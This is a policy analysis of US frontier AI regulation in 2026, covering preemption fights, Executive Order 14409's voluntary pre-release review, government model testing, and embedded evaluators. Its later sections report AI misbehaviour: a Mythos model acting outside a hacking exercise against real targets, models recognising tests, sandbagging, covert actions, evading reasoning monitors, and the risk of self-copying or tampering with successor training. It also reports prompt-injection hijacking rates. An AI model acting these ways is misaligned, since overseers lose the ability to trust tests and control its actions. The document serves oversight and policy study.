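The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. On 24 April it moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as lending and hiring. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some measures to promote diversity. Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before Trump's order.

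In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. The ban took effect on 1 August. The department filed a statement of interest, which let it argue without joining the case. It said the ban covered more than federal law does and would apply even to an artificial image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

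Neither case involved a frontier safety law, and the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those suits would be harder to win. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to rely on two arguments: that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, and that existing federal regulations override them. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California keep its rules on pork sold in the state, although farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The second argument requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state's, and there is no federal safety regulation of frontier models.

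A free-speech challenge looks more promising, because both laws require companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial content. But a summary of safety tests is more factual than a company's views on hate speech, so a court might well treat it differently.

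The funding threat depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was due on 11 March 2026. Commerce had still not published it as of a May newsletter from Jenner & Block (2026). The delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline was counted from the list's publication.

The advisers produced their recommendations on 20 March. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under this proposal, states could still enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalise developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

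A ban on regulating development would probably eliminate most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the White House proposed that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers. It proposed no mandatory tests and opposed any new federal body to write AI rules. CSET inferred that the administration would rather have Congress ban state action in these areas and then not act itself. The framework does not bind Congress, but it gave companies reason to think they might get preemption without accepting new safety duties.

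### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can leave stricter state rules in place (a floor) or replace them (a ceiling). Suppose Congress required developers to give CAISI access to each new frontier model for 30 days before release and to report critical safety incidents within ten days. Suppose also that a company with $2 billion in revenue learned of such an incident on 1 March 2027.

If the federal law is a floor, the company must report to New York by 4 March, to the federal government by 11 March and to California by 16 March. If it is a ceiling, only the federal deadline applies. A ceiling can therefore be weaker than one state's law, here New York's, and stricter than another's, here California's.

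Suppose New York requires 60 days of testing instead of the federal 30. If the federal rule were a floor, the company would have to wait the extra month before offering its model in New York, and it might delay the launch everywhere rather than leave out such a large market. If the federal rule were a ceiling, New York could not require the extra month. The failed moratorium would have restricted states as a ceiling does, but without imposing any federal duties on companies.

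The case for a federal ceiling is strongest for pre-release testing. One demanding state could in effect set the release date for the whole country, and several states could demand different tests of the same model. State officials also generally lack access to the classified information needed to judge some nuclear and cyber risks. These arguments are much weaker for disclosure, because a company can publish the same safety framework in every state. Congress could therefore set a ceiling for pre-release tests and a floor for safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

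### What each side would give up

Companies and their allies want one national rule instead of what the White House calls "fifty discordant ones". The complaint is reasonable for AI law as a whole. By Reason's count, states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering nearly 1,000 more when the moratorium failed. It is less convincing for frontier safety, where only three states have acted and New York rewrote its law to match California's. Both states also let their regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, although New York would still require a copy of each report. For now the duplication mostly means different deadlines and some extra paperwork.

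The companies' more serious worry is what states might pass next, and the states worry about losing the power to pass it. Since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a test, a federal testing mandate would not displace any existing state testing rule. But a federal ceiling on state rules could stop California from closing the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, and leave that to a Congress that has yet to pass any frontier safety law. It could also leave enforcement entirely to federal officials, who might not want to do it.

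A time limit would make a federal ceiling less risky for the states. The House draft of June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Three years is still a long time in this industry, since OpenAI could release about 17 models in that period at its late-2025 pace.

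Chemical makers accepted a similar trade in 2016, but in that case Congress strengthened federal review in the same law that limited state regulation. Supporters of state AI laws have good reason to insist that preemption and testing requirements pass together, because a company that has already won preemption has little incentive to help pass a testing law.

State officials do not object to federal regulation itself. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Some of the proposals drawn up in November for the new Congress would leave stronger state laws in force.

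## April–August 2026: the White House adopts voluntary review before release

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and proposed no mandatory federal tests. By the end of June, it had ordered agencies to set up a review of powerful models before release and had persuaded OpenAI to hold one back from the public. It still opposed legally requiring companies to take part. The change began with a model that Anthropic decided not to sell to the public.

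### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

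Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it. Early access was meant to give defenders time to fix newly found flaws before attackers could exploit them. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

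The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had already patched the flaws Anthropic described, so the announcement is hard to dismiss as marketing, even though Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing its product as uniquely powerful.

### Why officials changed course

The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials could previously treat AI hacking as a future risk, but now a company had found specific flaws in software that the government uses. The administration could also present a review of such models as cyber defence, which it already supported, rather than as AI regulation.

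Officials also wanted to use the model. After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obstructed its work for federal agencies. By late April the NSA was already using Mythos, and, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026), the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use the model.

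When Anthropic proposed expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120, the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own work. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). The objection may have delayed the expansion, but on 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

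In early May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails to beat China.

### The draft Trump declined to sign

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May. He called off the ceremony while some invited executives were still travelling to Washington, and told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He was worried about competition with China, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), although some of Nextgov's sources blamed the delay on chief executives who could not attend.

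Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gives a more political explanation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the AI adviser David Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and dismissed the order as something wanted by "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. OpenAI, however, reportedly supported the draft.

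The best evidence of the draft's terms is the leaked copy quoted in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to models up to 90 days before wider release. The draft also ruled out mandatory licensing in the words that Trump later signed, as quoted by Lawfare. Some reports made the draft sound compulsory. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) described it as creating "a government testing regime", and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it called on developers to submit models at least, rather than at most, 90 days before release, though it added that participation would be voluntary.

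Trump signed a very similar order 12 days later. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes. The signed version cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, a concession to opponents of the draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

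### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) were jointly responsible for the work. They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

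The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model, but the wording is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. In the text printed in the Federal Register, developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out. The NSA will probably decide, because the threshold is secret and few people outside the agency will know it.

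The order counts the government's 30 days of access back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. It sets no minimum period for government access, so a developer could offer five days. It also does not specify how long trusted partners have the model before public release.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The partners' early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and make critical infrastructure safer from attack. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry volunteers to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The arrangement resembles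 Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose who takes part.

The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance for the development, publication, release or distribution of models, but it leaves officials' other legal powers intact. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days.

Trump's executive order does not specify what should happen if reviewers conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, had reported the same gap in the May draft. Under the order alone, the developer could release the model anyway.

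### One model from training to release

Suppose an American company finishes training a model in September 2026, does not plan to publish its weights, and cooperates fully. The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the sequence set out in the order.

| Date | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company finishes training and starts its own tests | The company |
| 7 September | It asks whether this is a covered frontier model, and the answer is yes | The company chooses to ask; the NSA sets the threshold |
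| 14 September | Government reviewers get access | The company |
| 14 October | Trusted partners get access and start fixing flaws | The company and the government choose them together |
| 11 November | The public gets access | The company |

The public waits 58 days from the start of the government's access, although the order mentions only 30. The 58-day wait is almost as long as the average interval between OpenAI's releases in late 2025, which was 63 days. The company could shorten the wait by giving reviewers or partners less time, and it could use the model internally during the wait.

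If the model fell below the threshold, the company could release it to everyone in September. It could also release the model then without asking first, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. But it would risk the Commerce Department using export controls against it, as the department did against Anthropic.

Officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the release version, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Reviewers who test a nearly finished model learn more about the product people will use, including its safeguards, but the company has less time to fix what they find.

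### Two releases that did not go to plan

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later Commerce imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch both off.

The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release. American and British officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US officials issued the directive after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic complained that officials had not explained the security concern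 in the letter and had described their evidence only verbally.

Anthropic then tried the same task on weaker models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, Commerce withdrew a product over a capability that competing products already offered. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

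Before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government more access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and provide computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

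OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was due for release while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick reportedly phoned Sam Altman to advise against even the limited launch until other agencies had approved it (Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*).

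OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with about 20 partners. The company wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had to approve each one. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would be generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began.

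A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official was right about the law. But Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 a week earlier, and OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products in one evening, so few companies would have thought it safe to refuse the request.

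Companies also restrict models without being asked. In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it began accepting applications from security professionals for three levels of access to its most capable models.

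### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as those three, among the participants. The White House would not say who had seen the document, so it is hard to tell which companies agreed to submit models and which only attended the briefing.

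The framework's contents are known mainly from leaks to Axios. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. During the government's review, the framework would limit which employees could use a model, and require a high-security environment and a log of everyone who opened the model. These precautions matter because a stolen copy would defeat the purpose of a controlled release. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether they might include foreign governments.

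The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, the government declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

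### Objections and replies

The order's benchmark would miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a virus. It also does not test whether a model might escape human control, unless that ability shows up as skill at hacking. The administration can reply that Mythos had made cyberattacks the urgent problem, and that CAISI's separate agreements with companies cover biological and chemical risks. Starting with hacking also has a practical advantage, because a bank given early access to a model can patch its software, while a hospital has no similar way to protect patients from a new virus. That is a good argument for giving cyber defenders a head start, but it does not explain why the government should review only hacking ability before release.

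The exclusion of open models is harder to defend, because nobody can recall published weights. According to the leaks, the framework avoids restricting open models after release, when restrictions would be least effective. It could have offered developers a review before publication, when they can still change their minds. The administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and a review might slow them down, but if the review were voluntary, developers could decide for themselves whether to accept the delay.

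Officials declined to publish the framework in the same month that they had planned a public event to promote it. Both companies and campaigners have complained about the secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with it and that critics warned the government might be deciding who gets a head start. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that companies that have not read the rules may decide not to take part.

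Classifying the benchmark makes sense, because publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass and might show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about most. Companies also want the government to protect their trade secrets. These concerns do not explain why the framework, which the order did not classify, has to stay private. A White House official told Axios only that the government does not broadcast everything unclassified to everyone. The government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any of the tests.

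Critics also object to letting the NSA set the standard and judge models against it. No outsider can check whether it treats two companies alike, and the order provides no appeal. The NSA also has its own interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems and can use the same flaws that defenders want to fix. But the NSA probably knows more about real attacks than any other agency. The framework reportedly involves officials from several offices in each review, and CAISI did the final testing of GPT-5.6.

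CAISI, however, has become a weaker counterweight. The administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was not total, since CAISI helped publish an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) said that CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

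The most serious objection is that officials can get much of the effect of a licence without the legal limits that come with one. A licensing law would normally give a company written reasons for a refusal and a way to challenge it. OpenAI had neither when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and no published rule set how long the restrictions would last. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the system voluntary in form but noted how much institutional machinery it created. EY reported fears that companies declining to take part would face greater risks.

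The administration answers that companies remain free to refuse. It can also point out that the delay to GPT-5.6 was short, and that Congress would have taken far longer to create a review of any kind. OpenAI defended its cooperation as the "strongest path to broader availability", but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Anthropic instead concluded from its own experience that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that sets a fair and transparent process and applies equally to every frontier developer.

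## 2024–2026: what tests of AI models have found and what they can show

A law that blocked unsafe releases, as Anthropic now wants, would depend on officials being able to identify them. Government testers have examined frontier models since 2024 and have been fairly good at comparing them and finding specific flaws, but they have no test that can establish that a model is safe.

### How testers run an evaluation

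A dangerous-capability evaluation turns a particular harm, such as a break-in to a company's network, into tasks that testers can set and score safely. In cybersecurity, a model often has to get into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In biology, testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills.

What testers can conclude depends on their access. Tests of a model's public version show what users can get while the safeguards hold, and tests of a version without safeguards show what someone could do after defeating them. Some testers can also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, which may reveal why the model failed. Testing an early version leaves more time to fix problems, but that version may differ from the product. OpenAI told the Future of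 Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

Testers must also draw out everything the model can do by giving it tools, improving its instructions and letting it try repeatedly. They call this elicitation. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute showed how much this effort matters. Its staff tried to hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, by planting malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, and the best new one they devised worked 81 percent of the time on the same model.

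Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten simulated attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A raw score means little without a comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares them with skilled people by timing the people on software tasks. In August 2025, it estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the tasks that take those people about two hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5's hacking, deception and ability to plan laboratory work.

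Other trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. In one that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic couldn't rule out that this improvement was dangerous, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Developers mostly decide for themselves what score is worrying, but a law with a pass standard would give that decision to officials.

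### What government testers have found

The American and British institutes published their first joint results in late 2024, for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. US staff gave each model 40 public hacking challenges. Sonnet solved 32.5 percent and o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best other model. On tasks that involved improving other AI models, Sonnet achieved 57 percent of the best human improvement, compared with 48 percent for the comparison model. Publicly known tricks got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. Neither institute said whether the models were safe to release, and both models are now long out of date.

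After the institute became CAISI in 2025, its most detailed public reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow planted malicious instructions. With a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI had some interest in this result because its job includes promoting American AI, but a biased choice of tests probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

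The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had no power to order the repair but didn't need it, because OpenAI had no reason to leave the flaws in place. That lack of power would matter more if a fix were expensive or delayed a launch.

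In 2026 CAISI published results for more Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. It also tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but the public learned about those tests mainly from the companies. CAISI now has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### CAISI's budget and the work a mandate would bring

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 50 specialists and leave nothing for computing. IFP estimated that even a limited centre that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would need $26 million a year.

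CAISI's workload under a mandate would depend on how often companies release models. If the five companies with agreements each matched OpenAI's pace of late 2025, one model every 63 days, they would release about 29 models a year. CAISI would then be testing two or three models at any time if each review took 30 days, and three or four if each took 45. If it spent all its current funding on these reviews, it would have about $520,000 per model. That is enough for standard tests, but probably not for large trials with human participants or a long search for weaknesses in safeguards.

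The House discussion draft of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), or about $3.4 million per model. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. President Trump's budget proposal for 2027 would cut funding for NIST, CAISI's parent body, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

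Some on the right, however, support more money for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to establish the centre in law and give it more funding, partly to protect its work from changes of administration.

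### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 tasks in which it could do something seriously harmful, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is:

**(1 − p)^3,000**

A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a model does complete them all, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails no more than about once in 1,000 tasks. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3 divided by n.

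If users gave the model 100 million similar tasks a day, a failure rate at the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

Even then, the calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real use. Attackers look for the requests most likely to get a harmful answer, so they may see a much higher failure rate than ordinary users do. The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that contained another incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company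 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

A small test can be informative when the model fails. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute ran the company's Mythos 5 model through a hacking exercise 43 times, and in nine runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Nine failures in 43 runs imply a true rate of roughly 11 to 35 percent under those conditions. The testers had allowed internet access and used a version without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's public models, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But 43 runs were enough to show that the problem existed. The incident also showed that testing can itself cause harm if the testers don't isolate the model properly.

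### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. It is less of a problem for tests of ability, since a model can't break into a system merely by knowing that the system is a mock-up. The danger in tests of ability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

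In 2025, Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test, and the researchers found that this reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

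Newer models have made test results harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The system card, the safety report released with the model, said that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. An equal score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model recognises more tests. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so its chain of thought is a less reliable way to find out whether it has noticed a test. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both findings in a review of the card.

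Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by checking how a model behaves in real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

### Dangers outside the release window

A model can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights, because users connect it to new tools, find better instructions, run many copies together and bypass its safeguards. Testers can measure resistance only to the attacks they think of. Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards despite extensive testing before its release.

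Unreleased models can also cause harm. On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally, which it rated slightly above Mythos 5 overall. A mandate that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Companies use such models to write code and run experiments, often giving them wide access to company systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model with bad goals could run unauthorised copies of itself inside a company or tamper with the training of its successor. It also notes that the Hugging Face hack arose long before the stage when outsiders usually test a finished model.

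Much of this risk depends on the company as well as the model. An outside tester with a copy of the model can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it, or what managers do after an alarm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally over a set period, regardless of what they were about to release. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with another research group, Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

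Companies' own rules may not cover internal use either. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that a compliance framework Anthropic had adopted had no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

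Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this (METR, 2026). The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

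The October 2026 review covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

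The finding of "low risk" is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the main reason for it will weaken as models improve. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

In November METR reviewed the same report's section on AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This time METR had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic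 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, but readers can't check the reasoning.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The table compares three of the arrangements.

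| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Company's control over findings | No veto; can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Same, and no publication about internal-only models |

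The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because pre-release tests miss those models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is not taking payment from OpenAI.

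Sam Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI had retreated from the pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

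Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, some with close friends at AI companies, and that it accepts free use of the companies' models for research. METR takes no payment for its assessments and has been open about those friendships, and its published criticism of Anthropic suggests that the ties have not silenced it. The objection about legal authority is much harder to answer, because an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hold back when a finding would seriously harm the company.

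### What kind of mandate the limits support

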